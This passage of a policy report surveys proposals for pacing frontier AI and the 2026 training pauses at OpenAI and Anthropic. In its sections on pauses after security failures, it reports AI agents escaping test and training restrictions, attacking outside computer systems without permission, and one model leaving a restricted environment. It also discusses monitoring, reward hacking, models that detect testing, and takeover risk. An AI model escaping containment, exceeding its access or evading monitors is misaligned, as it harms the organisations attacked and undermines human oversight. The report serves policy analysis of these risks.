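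| Payment comes later | Instalment cost, such as the yearly bill for continuing that work | Hand-tying, such as a public promise that would be embarrassing to break |

Suppose that dominating its rivals would be worth 100 to an aggressive government and nothing to a peaceful one, and that an early war would cost either of them 30. An aggressive government would gladly pay 20 to look peaceful, avoid the war and collect its 100 later. Sunk and instalment costs therefore prove almost nothing, because both kinds of government would pay them. A penalty of 20 for breaking the promise wouldn't work either, since the aggressive government would still come out 80 ahead. A penalty of 120 would work. The rival wouldn't even need to know which kind of government it faced, because neither would gain by attacking. (The numbers are invented, but the reasoning follows Patell and Guest's formal model.)

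A great shift in power weakens a promise of restraint because the gain from breaking it can outgrow the penalty. If AI raised the value of domination from 100 to 1,000, a penalty of 120 would no longer deter anyone. A country made enormously rich by AI might not care about a financial penalty, and one that no longer needed allies might not care about losing their good opinion. American voters also might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary.

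Promises of restraint also become less reliable when leaders change. A president can sincerely renounce domination and then lose an election, or stay in office and change his or her mind after gaining power. Rivals have no precedent to judge by, because no government has ever held so much power. Appointing officials with a history of caution helps a little, and so does regular diplomacy, which at least shows whether a government's aims are shifting.

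Patell and Guest think reducible costs are more promising because these costs don't depend on anyone's disapproval. For example, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. But nobody knows how many chips would be enough, and a country with overwhelming power might take them back by force.

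The strongest measures would remove the option to attack. Developers might build AI systems that could not or would not help with an attack on another country, or weapons that could fire only after an enemy had struck. But nobody can yet make AI systems refuse reliably, and rivals would have to check every known system and satisfy themselves that no secret one existed. Even a harmless system might invent something the army could use, or help to build a successor without the same limits. A weapon that fires only in self-defence has to detect an attack, and both sides would have reasons to fool it. A weapon that does not work inside another country's borders would be easier to trust, since it only has to detect its own location.

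Patell and Guest think the United States would be very unlikely to accept the more drastic measures today. The milder ones include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the published rules for AI systems and giving Congress more control over first strikes, but none would be enough alone.

To justify a war, a rival has to believe that AI can give a decisive strategic advantage, that the United States is about to get one, and that the United States would use it to destroy the rival's independence. Fortunately, a rival is unlikely to be certain of all three. Suppose it would go to war only if it put the chance that all three are true above 30%. If it were certain of the first two and thought the third 60% likely, a promise of restraint would have to bring that 60% below 30% to keep the peace. If it gave each of the first two an 80% chance, the promise would only have to bring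 the third down to about 47%. The promise also need not last forever if the rival expects to catch up.

Some attempts at reassurance could reduce this helpful uncertainty. For example, a new American rule for weapons invented by AI might lead other countries to think such weapons were close.

### A pause among developers

Reassurance limits how the winner uses its power, but it leaves developers racing. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed in 2023 that the leading AI developers should stop together when one of them finds a serious danger. The scheme has five steps:

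1. Developers or outside auditors test each frontier model for dangerous abilities, such as helping to design biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it and similar models, and stops publishing related research.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and do the same.
4. Researchers find out why the model failed and add safeguards.
5. Work resumes once the models meet agreed safety standards.

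This addresses the problem in the two-team example, because competitors no longer carry on unchecked when one developer reports a danger. In the weakest version, developers pause only because of public pressure. They could instead sign a contract with one another, or all hire the same auditor, who would test their models and tell them all when to stop. Finally, governments could make the tests and pauses compulsory.

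Alaga and Schuett think the shared auditor is close to the best balance between what would be useful and what companies might accept. They admit that a pause could cost a company millions or even billions of dollars, and that a single developer outside the scheme might be enough to cause severe harm. A contract can't force a company to stop, since it may prefer to pay the penalty. Competitors who agree to halt production together might also break antitrust laws against collusion. If there were several auditors, a company that had fallen behind might try to trigger a pause to catch up.

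The scheme also needs answers to technical questions it leaves open, such as how dangerous an ability must be and which models count as similar. Companies would have a reason to design tests their models can pass. And if a model is already dangerous when it fails a test, stopping its training may not be enough.

### Domestic rules first

A government can bind every AI developer in its territory without a rival's agreement. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, describes four ways the United States could do this. The simplest is a temporary halt in which companies use all their computing power to serve customers. They would keep their revenue but could not train new frontier models. Human researchers could still make existing models run more efficiently, and companies might stockpile data for when the halt ended.

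The group would replace the halt with a longer-lasting rule. Companies might have to spend at least 70% of their computing power on customers and 25% on safety research whose results and code they publish, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Requiring publication would spare auditors the difficult job of deciding whether a project is really about safety, because a company that passed off ordinary research as safety research would be giving it to its competitors. But companies might avoid using their most advanced code in safety experiments, which would make the experiments less relevant.

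Alternatively, companies could wait nine months after training a model before letting it help with AI research. This would slow progress a lot if AI systems were improving one another very fast, and only a little otherwise. It would also delay when a system could sabotage the training of its successor.

AI Futures Project's preferred option is a legal limit on risk itself. The government would set the limit, and independent assessors with inside access to the companies would estimate whether each was keeping to it. The group's example limits the risk of a permanent AI takeover to about 1% a month from each of three companies, which would bring the combined risk to 40% in about 17 months. The group acknowledges that this risk is enormous, and compares it with the American aviation regulator's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. The takeover figures are illustrative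 and assume that the assessors put the risk of proceeding at full speed at 75%. The group is very unsure what the real risk would be.

A limit on risk would reward companies for using safer methods, whereas a fixed share of computing power slows careful and careless companies alike. The fixed share also gains most of its extra time while models are still fairly weak, although the group thinks time will be more valuable later. But under a risk limit, assessors would make subjective judgements under heavy pressure from companies, and a government could use those judgements to punish a company it disliked. A rule about computing power would be much harder to abuse in that way.

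The group disagrees about whether strict pacing should begin now or wait until AI can do all of a company's software engineering. All its members favour trying a moderate version immediately, such as reserving 5–20% of computing power for safety, so that auditors and officials gain experience. That seems sensible, since inexperienced officials could easily mishandle an emergency halt.

### Does slowing down let a rival win?

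One objection to an American slowdown is that it would hand the lead to China. AI Futures Project estimates that American companies are four to eight months ahead. It thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese companies could no longer learn from new American models. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, put the time gained at only about six months. On either estimate, slowing down alone could give the United States at most about a year for safety research.

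If the United States slowed AI development, it could speed up again if Chinese dominance seemed imminent. Slowing down might even lengthen its lead, since American companies can't yet protect their models from foreign spies. If a company races to build a very powerful system and spies steal it a week later, the company's lead lasts only a week. But slowing down would help in this way only if companies used the time to improve their security.

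In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Abiri (2025) gives a broader reply. He attacks the "Regulation Sacrifice", his term for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. American politicians acted on this belief in 2025, when the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Supporters warned that the country might otherwise lose to China, but the ban never became law.

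According to Abiri, the belief rests on promises that deregulation will produce a lasting lead, faster innovation and greater security. But he reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. It makes little sense to give up permanent protections for an advantage that disappears so quickly. America's lead in MIRVs disappeared in much the same way in the 1970s.

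However, a short lead leaves little time to pause. A lead of a few months might also be decisive if the first superintelligence let its owner stop everyone else. Abiri's argument is therefore stronger for ordinary economic and military competition than for that scenario, which is the one that most worries people who want to race.

Abiri argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment, and that environmental standards helped create carmakers such as Tesla and BYD. He acknowledges that much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules. That research may apply to testing requirements or liability for AI, but it provides little evidence about rules meant to slow companies down.

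His case on security is more persuasive. Without safeguards, each country's systems could help foreign propagandists and terrorists as well as its own army, and a system that nobody can control is dangerous whoever builds it. Whether a pause is worth the risk then depends partly on how bad a rival's victory would be. Suppose a pause cut the chance of disaster from 40% to 20% and, if there was no disaster, raised the chance of a rival winning from 10% to 20%. It would be worthwhile even for someone who thought both outcomes equally bad. If it cut the chance of disaster only from 20% to 15% and raised the rival's chance from 10% to 40%, it would be a mistake for anyone who thought a rival's victory more than about a fifth as bad as a disaster. (These numbers are invented too.)

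### An agreement that countries can check

An international agreement could gain much more time, because the rival would slow down too. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want the United States and China to lead a coalition that prevents anyone from building superintelligence until it is safe. They expect this to take a long time, possibly decades.

The proposed agreement would ban training any model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. The limit is below the 2025 frontier, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that many operations. People could keep using existing models.

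Countries would locate existing AI chips, track new ones, and keep any group with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, in monitored buildings. Inspectors would check whether the chips were training new models or running old ones. This system would be far more intrusive than the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections and which the Soviet Union secretly broke.

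The agreement would also restrict research, because better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given level of ability. By one estimate, the amount needed falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that now needs 100 times the permitted computing power would fit under the limit in a little over four years. Countries would interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers to find out whether anyone was working on forbidden methods.

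Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their proposed treaty, the world would give up useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, and investors would lose money. Inspections might leak secrets, and governments could abuse their new powers to monitor chips and researchers. A country that broke the agreement might still have enough chips to build a dangerous system before others could stop it. They think racing is worse, but concede that there is no political will for such a treaty today. They suggest starting with less demanding steps, such as sharing information.

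Ending the agreement could be dangerous too. AI Futures Project warns that countries would accumulate computing power they weren't using to improve AI, so if the agreement collapsed, progress could resume much faster than before. The group has therefore proposed giving countries the ability to destroy one another's computing power if the deal broke down. This might make leaving less attractive, but it would also give each country a powerful weapon against the others' economies.

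Of these routes, only international agreement could provide the years of delay some safety researchers want. It is also the slowest to arrange, as the failure of the Baruch Plan suggests. Countries can also pursue the other routes, which could begin sooner and give officials and auditors practice in checking compliance.

### The closing window

Governments may also wait until no agreement can work. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, asks what could make it impossible for them to restrain AI even if they all wanted to. Barnett helped to write the proposed international agreement and takes a version of it as the system that governments might lose. He identifies 15 ways of losing it, in four groups:

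| What goes wrong | Example | Can governments reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| They can't monitor the hardware | Chips spread through smuggling and sales to many small buyers | Usually difficult |
| Limits on training stop working | Better methods let people train dangerous models on a few chips | Difficult or almost impossible |
| Someone builds or releases a dangerous model | Criminals copy the model, or it spreads by itself | Almost impossible |
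| Restraint becomes politically unacceptable | The economy depends on AI, or companies block new rules | Reversible or difficult |

Better methods reduce the computing power a given model needs each year, with estimates ranging from threefold to sixtyfold. At the sixtyfold rate, a model that now needs 100 times the limit would fall below it in less than 14 months.

Building a dangerous model matters so much because a model that may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train can then run on a small group of chips. The largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which many home computers can store. A developer could delete a dangerous model, but couldn't prove to a rival that no copies remained.

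Bostrom's advice to pause only after building superintelligence faces a serious difficulty, because during the pause every rival would have to trust that nobody was secretly using the finished system or had stolen a copy. Barnett therefore wants governments to be able to stop before anyone trains a dangerous model, even though safety researchers might learn less at that stage.

Barnett admits that nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or which model would be the first that governments couldn't contain. He concludes that they should act early. Someone could make the same argument in any year, so it would be a weak reason to halt AI now. It is a better reason for inexpensive preparations that keep the option of a halt open.

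His suggestions include building location trackers into new chips, funding research on monitoring, requiring companies to report what their models can do, and exchanging information with China. He would also restrict exports of chip-making equipment and encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips. These last two steps have a bigger drawback than the others, because they leave a few countries and companies in control of the hardware everyone else depends on.

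If governments lost this particular system, they could still hold companies liable for harm or require them to report accidents, although Barnett points out that these measures give much less assurance. They might be enough if AI causes mostly limited harms, but they would do little to reassure a government that suspected its rival of secretly training a superintelligence.

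## What have AI developers held back so far?

Leading AI developers have delayed training for days or weeks and kept some finished models from the public for months. Most of the delays in 2026 followed security failures, and each company decided for itself when to resume. The main exception is Anthropic's postponement of its next model, which the company announced on 30 November as a precaution rather than in response to an incident.

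### Promises and caution before 2026

In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that a race to build artificial general intelligence would leave developers no time for safety precautions. It defined artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building it first, OpenAI promised to stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The details would depend on the case, but the promise would typically apply once the project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

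OpenAI is not known to have acted on the promise. If the AI Futures Project's forecasts are right, some company may already be that close. But OpenAI also judges whether a rival is safety-conscious enough to deserve its help, so it can decide that no rival qualifies.

Google built Meena in 2020 and LaMDA in 2021, chatbots that could talk about almost anything, but did not open them to the public at the time. Executives worried that false or offensive answers would damage Google's reputation. A chatbot might also have drawn people away from the search pages that carried Google's advertisements. Google announced a competitor, Bard, 68 days after OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Anthropic had also trained a first version of Claude in 2022 and held it back, partly for fear of setting off a race. It released Claude in March 2023, after ChatGPT had succeeded.

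In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorts models into safety levels and requires stronger precautions at each higher level. The company committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build them but could not yet follow the safety procedures for their level. It also promised to define level 4 by the time its models reached level 3.

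Anthropic has since revised these promises. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that in May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 under level 3 protections without fully defining level 4. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to an October 2024 revision. Anthropic later added that its current policy specified which abilities would require level 4. Obsolete replied that the policy still lacked the detailed warning tests the company had originally promised.

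The third version of the policy, from 2026, requires a pause only when Anthropic is ahead. It must then "delay AI development and deployment as needed" until it has a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead. This fits the race models, but it is a much weaker promise than the one from 2023. Neither version bound Anthropic very tightly, because the company can rewrite the policy whenever it likes.

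### From Mythos Preview to the July letter

In spring 2026 a leak revealed that Anthropic had a new model, Mythos, which it believed was a step change in cyber capabilities. Mowshowitz, in *AI #162*, noted that the company was keeping the model in-house until it was ready. In April Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so that they could fix flaws in important software before attackers had anything comparable.

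Anthropic held back the model's release but not its development, and could still use the model itself. The arrangement also gave a few organisations exclusive access to a very powerful tool, and Davidson and colleagues count such access among the things that could help someone seize power. A public release would have given the tool to criminals too, so limited access was probably safer for a while, but it would be worrying as a permanent arrangement.

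In a June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, drew on the model to argue that the government should regulate frontier models like airliners. Qualified outsiders would test each model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a model's release. Until then, Anthropic had mostly supported laws that make developers disclose their safety procedures. Nobody knew what form the dangers would take, and Amodei thought a more detailed law would probably have missed the most important ones. He thought measures stricter than those for airliners could wait until AI was more comparable to the material for a nuclear weapon.

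Anthropic also wrote that month that the world should "have the option to slow or temporarily pause" AI development, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A day earlier, OpenAI had argued that democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, should set the rules. These positions are compatible but differ on who should act first.

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed the letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and that progress could then outpace anyone's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI development, because every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic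 pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter within hours.

### Pauses after security failures

In the summer of 2026, AI agents from both companies got past the restrictions on their tests or training and used or attacked other organisations' computer systems without permission.

On 18 August, OpenAI described its response in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error and is rewarded for success. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, with no start date. Besides the security failures, it cited early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of cyber ability in OpenAI's safety rules.

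Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, and Fortune (2026) reports that other research and product work did too. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that the delay might be the first time a frontier developer had publicly slowed a model because of cyber concerns. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos Preview for much the same reason, so the new step was to slow development as well as release.

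OpenAI spent the time isolating its research computers from the internet and extending automated monitoring to more of the training. The company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something suspicious. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary and staff can't show within another 30 minutes that it was false, they are supposed to stop the activity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. The two companies have quantified few other downsides of caution.

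In early September, Anthropic revealed that it too had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Nolan quotes Roon, a commentator widely believed to work at OpenAI, who asked the companies to act next time "before there's any absurd loss of control events".

OpenAI paused again after a research model got out of a restricted training environment on 20 September. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that this pause was broader, covering training, evaluations and any use of the most capable models with tools. OpenAI also abandoned the training of the model involved and planned to start a new run.

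During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. They found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI announced the resumption 22 days later, on 23 October.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that a review earlier in the year by two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, had found several further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told the groups it had since patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but the groups had not verified this. OpenAI did learn from the September pause, and such learning is what makes waiting worthwhile. But OpenAI decided for itself when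 it had learned enough, even though it had an interest in resuming.

### The September appeals and the White House accord

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) went further than he had in June and asked for slower progress. His first reason was recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build more capable models, which then help to build the next ones. He thought this had drastically sped up AI development since about the summer. His second reason was the security failures. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents that behaved as badly but were more capable could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

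Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models are much more informative, so he believed that an extra year or two of safety research could now greatly reduce the risk. Bostrom likewise argues that a pause is most useful when researchers have a powerful system to study. Neither can say how many months of research would be enough.

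Amodei proposed three steps, which companies and governments could take in any order:

- AI companies would admit embedded evaluators, outside experts with access like an employee's, who check whether a company keeps its safety promises. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in a similar way.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law stands in the way.
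- Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side could check what the other was doing.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step immediately, whatever its rivals did.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed within days. Exame's *Podemos perder o controle para a IA se corrida superar segurança* (2026) reports that he wrote that pacing did not mean stopping, and that progress would stay fast but should be slower than it otherwise could be. He thought governments were most needed for international coordination, and that companies should first do what they could themselves. Satya Nadella of Microsoft also welcomed a deliberate pace. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in an essay for OpenAI that the company would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", but that this would not be enough. TechSpot reports that the agreement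 between rivals had already helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit.

On 29 September the US government and leading developers agreed to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Altman later described it as an agreement to establish safety standards and best practices, and Amodei credited it with advocating industry-wide steps similar to embedded evaluators. It gave the companies some political cover for working together. But two months later Amodei was asking for a law, so he evidently did not think the accord was enough.

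### Anthropic's delay and Amodei's proposed law

On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced what Anthropic was already doing and what he thought the law should require of everyone. He again rejected a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first major stage of building a model, in which it learns to predict text from a very large collection of data. Amodei promised to extend the delay if he was not satisfied with the company's safety and security by January.

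Anthropic used the delay to move staff and repair its systems. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. It also fixed over 18,000 security issues and built restricted computing clusters to make its most sensitive models harder to steal.

Anthropic postponed the general release of some advanced models that had not met its standards, and limited its own use of one model while tests continued, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*.

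Finally, Anthropic will wait 14 days before it lets an advanced new model help build its successors. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* notes that this is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends for the whole industry. He said the company might lengthen the wait, and that even a short one keeps a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation.

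His proposed law has five parts:

1. Companies would assess the risks of a frontier model before training it or using it internally, as well as before selling it.
2. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test models, and regulators could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable.
3. Embedded evaluators would work inside every frontier company.
4. Companies would wait, at first for 60 to 90 days, before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.
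5. Further measures would control the overall pace of development.

In June, Amodei asked only for the power to block a model's release. The newer proposal also covers what happens inside the company. That makes sense if the danger can begin during training, as the summer's incidents suggested.

Like the nine-month wait that the AI Futures Project considered, this one would matter most if AI were speeding up development dramatically. Suppose each model has to help build the next one, and the wait simply adds to the time each generation takes. A company could then produce this many generations a year:

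| Time needed to build a model | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 30 days | 12.2 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 10 days | 36.5 | 15.2 | 5.2 | 3.7 |

Anthropic's 14-day wait has little effect at a pace of three models a year. If building a model took ten days, a 14-day wait would still allow 15 generations a year, while a 90-day wait would allow fewer than four. The longer wait would therefore limit runaway improvement, while the shorter one would mostly give researchers time to notice problems. Both would slow progress less if older models could do most of the same work in the meantime.

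### OpenAI's proposed limits

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued that people might be unable to control even a perfectly well-behaved AI if it was vastly beyond their understanding. They proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. Developers could raise these limits as safety methods and human abilities improved, but only after showing they had adequate safeguards.

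The waiting period in Amodei's plan limits how fast AI improves, but not how far. OpenAI's proposal would let developers move at any speed up to a fixed level of capability, then stop them all until they meet a condition. For the first limit, OpenAI wants the condition to concern how well people can monitor a model, because this has become harder as models have become more capable. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that the company did not explain how anyone would enforce the limits or what role governments would play.

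Altman and Brockman also wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. This is the closest thing in 2026 to a promise not to develop something. But OpenAI gives up nothing until it decides that building superintelligence would mean surrendering that control, and it names no outsider who could make that judgement.

### Is perplexity a good speed limit?

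A limit on capability requires a way to measure capability. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, combined with other tests. Pachocki had argued for perplexity as a measure a week earlier in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*.

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. If it typically gives the right token a probability of one half, its perplexity is 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, also called the loss, and a lower score is better. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* describes the abilities that Pachocki links to particular scores. The percentages below are calculated from those scores, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

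| Score | Typical probability given to the right token | What the models could do |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Hold a fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Reason usefully step by step |
| Below 0.80 | Above 45% | Transform work in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Unknown |

Pachocki says nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score. He expects more to appear between 0.68 and 0.70, but OpenAI does not know what they will be and may not be testing for them. That uncertainty is a good reason to stop and check for new abilities before going further, but it also means the first limit would be partly a guess, because nobody knows which score is dangerous.

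On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's figures and praised OpenAI for releasing its own. But he argued that perplexity alone would make a poor limit. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports his main objection, that reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining score. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, yet they score 127 and 149 on the capability index Anthropic uses. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, 0.876, but scores only 137. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

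Kaplan also warned that developers could easily manipulate the measure once it became a rule. They might respond to a limit on pretraining with more reinforcement learning, which can teach agents to chase a score by any available means if the rewards are flawed. Anthropic's models with more pretraining misbehaved slightly less in its automated tests, but better models are also more likely to detect when they are being tested.

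Other evidence supports his main point. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores although they are almost three years apart, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came after pretraining. Scores are hard to compare between companies because each company divides text into tokens differently and tests its models on different data. Pachocki acknowledges both weaknesses. InfoCom adds that OpenAI's scores come from its internal code, which outsiders can't check.

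Still, perplexity has an advantage over computing power as a basis for limits, because it also reflects better methods. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. California's AI safety law of 2025 uses that number as its threshold for a frontier model, so a rule based on computing power alone could miss some of the most capable systems.

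Kaplan prefers combining several measures: tests of finished models, direct tests of whether they can evade monitoring, estimates of how much AI is speeding up research, embedded auditors, and a waiting period before developers use a new model to help build the next one. Anthropic already uses or supports most of these, so his list suits his company, as perplexity may suit OpenAI. But his figures are a decisive argument against using perplexity alone. OpenAI proposed using perplexity alongside other evaluations, so the two companies disagree mainly about how much weight to give it.

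### What each company gave up

| What the company held back | How long | Trigger | Cost | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: public release of Mythos Preview | No end date at first | Its ability to find and exploit software flaws | Sales to most customers | The organisations with access could test the model |
| OpenAI: some reinforcement learning, August | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Security failures and Astra's cyber ability | Delayed research and extra computing power for monitoring | METR and Redwood reviewed the first incident |
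| Anthropic: training of unreleased models, summer | Several weeks | Security failures | No figure published | METR was to review the incidents |
| OpenAI: training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models, September | 11 days | Security failure | "Real competitive cost", and one abandoned training run | METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs |
| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | None, a precaution | Part of its lead, and the work of more than 100 staff | METR, within the access Anthropic allows |
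| Anthropic: release of some advanced models | Until they meet its standards | Models below those standards | Delayed sales | METR, within the same limits |
| Anthropic: use of new models to build successors | 14 days each | Fear of runaway self-improvement | Slightly slower research | METR, within the same limits |

None of these companies chose the strongest of the four forms of restraint, which is deciding not to develop something. Four of the seven acts were delays. The three acts that followed security failures count as restraint only if the term includes self-interested caution. A company whose agents break into other people's computers risks lawsuits, and OpenAI already faced a Senate investigation. Continuing as before might have harmed it more than losing two weeks of training.

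Anthropic's six-week delay is a better example, because the company could have gone ahead and had no recent incident to answer for. Mathur reports that Amodei considers six weeks substantial when the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. If Anthropic's nearest rival were three months behind, the delay would use up about half its lead. It would use up between an eighth and a quarter of its lead over Chinese developers, whom he puts 6 to 12 months behind.

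Withholding Mythos Preview and the later models is clearly a case of not releasing. The 14-day wait is a mild case of not exploiting an existing advantage, since Anthropic has the finished model but declines to use it for one purpose. The most important advantage is the ability to use AI to build better AI, and waiting 14 days gives up only a small part of it.

### Motives

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in December. He meant that Anthropic wanted rules that would protect it from competitors. The AI Daily Brief reported that critics said the same of the July letter, and described this and other complaints as having some merit.

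Rules about embedded evaluators and tests would indeed burden a new company more than a rich one. A waiting period could also help whichever company is ahead when it begins, because rivals could not use rapid self-improvement to overtake it. But other parts of Amodei's plan fit the accusation badly. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and AI companies to stay liable for harm even if they obeyed every rule. A company trying to capture its regulator would normally ask for one weak national law and protection from lawsuits. The wait would also most set back whichever company gained most from automated research, and METR's measurements suggest that Anthropic gains a lot.

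In China, Liu (2026) reported online commenters' doubts about OpenAI's August pause in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, an article for the business news service Yicai. They called the security work a black box, and some thought the pause was fashionable marketing. Others wondered whether "paused for safety" would become a standard excuse for training runs that had gone badly. Liu noted that OpenAI was under pressure from investors at the time. Its revenue had grown by 18% in a quarter, to $6.7 billion, while its operating loss had reached $12.3 billion.

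OpenAI's later conduct is some evidence that its pause was sincere. It published reports on embarrassing incidents, which it is unlikely to have done for marketing, and it let METR and Redwood look for weaknesses. But nobody outside the company can tell how well the halted runs had been going, so the pause might still have been an excuse. That gives a rival deciding whether to slow down little reason to follow.

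### How much did the pauses slow anything?

Less than six weeks after OpenAI resumed training, and about two months after Amodei's first appeal, Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, with improvements in coding, reasoning and image understanding. This did not break any promise, because Amodei had written that pacing did not mean halting technical progress, and Altman had written that progress would remain fast. But the public would have noticed little of the pacing, since a customer who compared the models on sale in August and November would have seen rapid improvement throughout.

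Research also continued during the delays. Anthropic postponed its large pretraining run but kept smaller research projects going, some of which may produce better training methods. Barnett cites yearly efficiency gains of threefold to sixtyfold. At those rates, a run that starts six weeks late needs 12% to 38% less computing power to reach the same capability. Anthropic could use the saving to train a better model than the one it would have started training in November, so the postponement may delay capabilities by less than six weeks. Moving staff from research to safety slows the search for better methods, and is probably the more important part of the measure.

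Some critics of the July letter also asked why the companies wanted Washington to stop work that they could stop themselves. The signers had already answered that nobody wants to slow down alone. Anthropic, for example, thinks a wait of 60 to 90 days would be right if everyone had to observe it, but has adopted 14 days on its own. Reluctance to slow down alone may not explain the whole difference, since Anthropic may also want to try a short wait first.

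Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an organisation that works on AI standards, welcomed the summer pauses but thought serious preventive controls were still missing. He told Nolan that the world needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". The November delay is an improvement by that standard because it came with a date and a reason, but Anthropic has not published a test that its safeguards must pass in January.

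Mowshowitz supports much of Amodei's plan, including his positions on state laws and liability, but thinks it falls well short of what is needed. Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which companies copy one another's good practices to attract staff and customers. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which encourages others to do the same, and that even its best practices are "woefully inadequate". Amodei asserts that careful developers can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz thinks Amodei never shows why this should hold for systems much more capable than today's, or how he would find out in time if it didn't.

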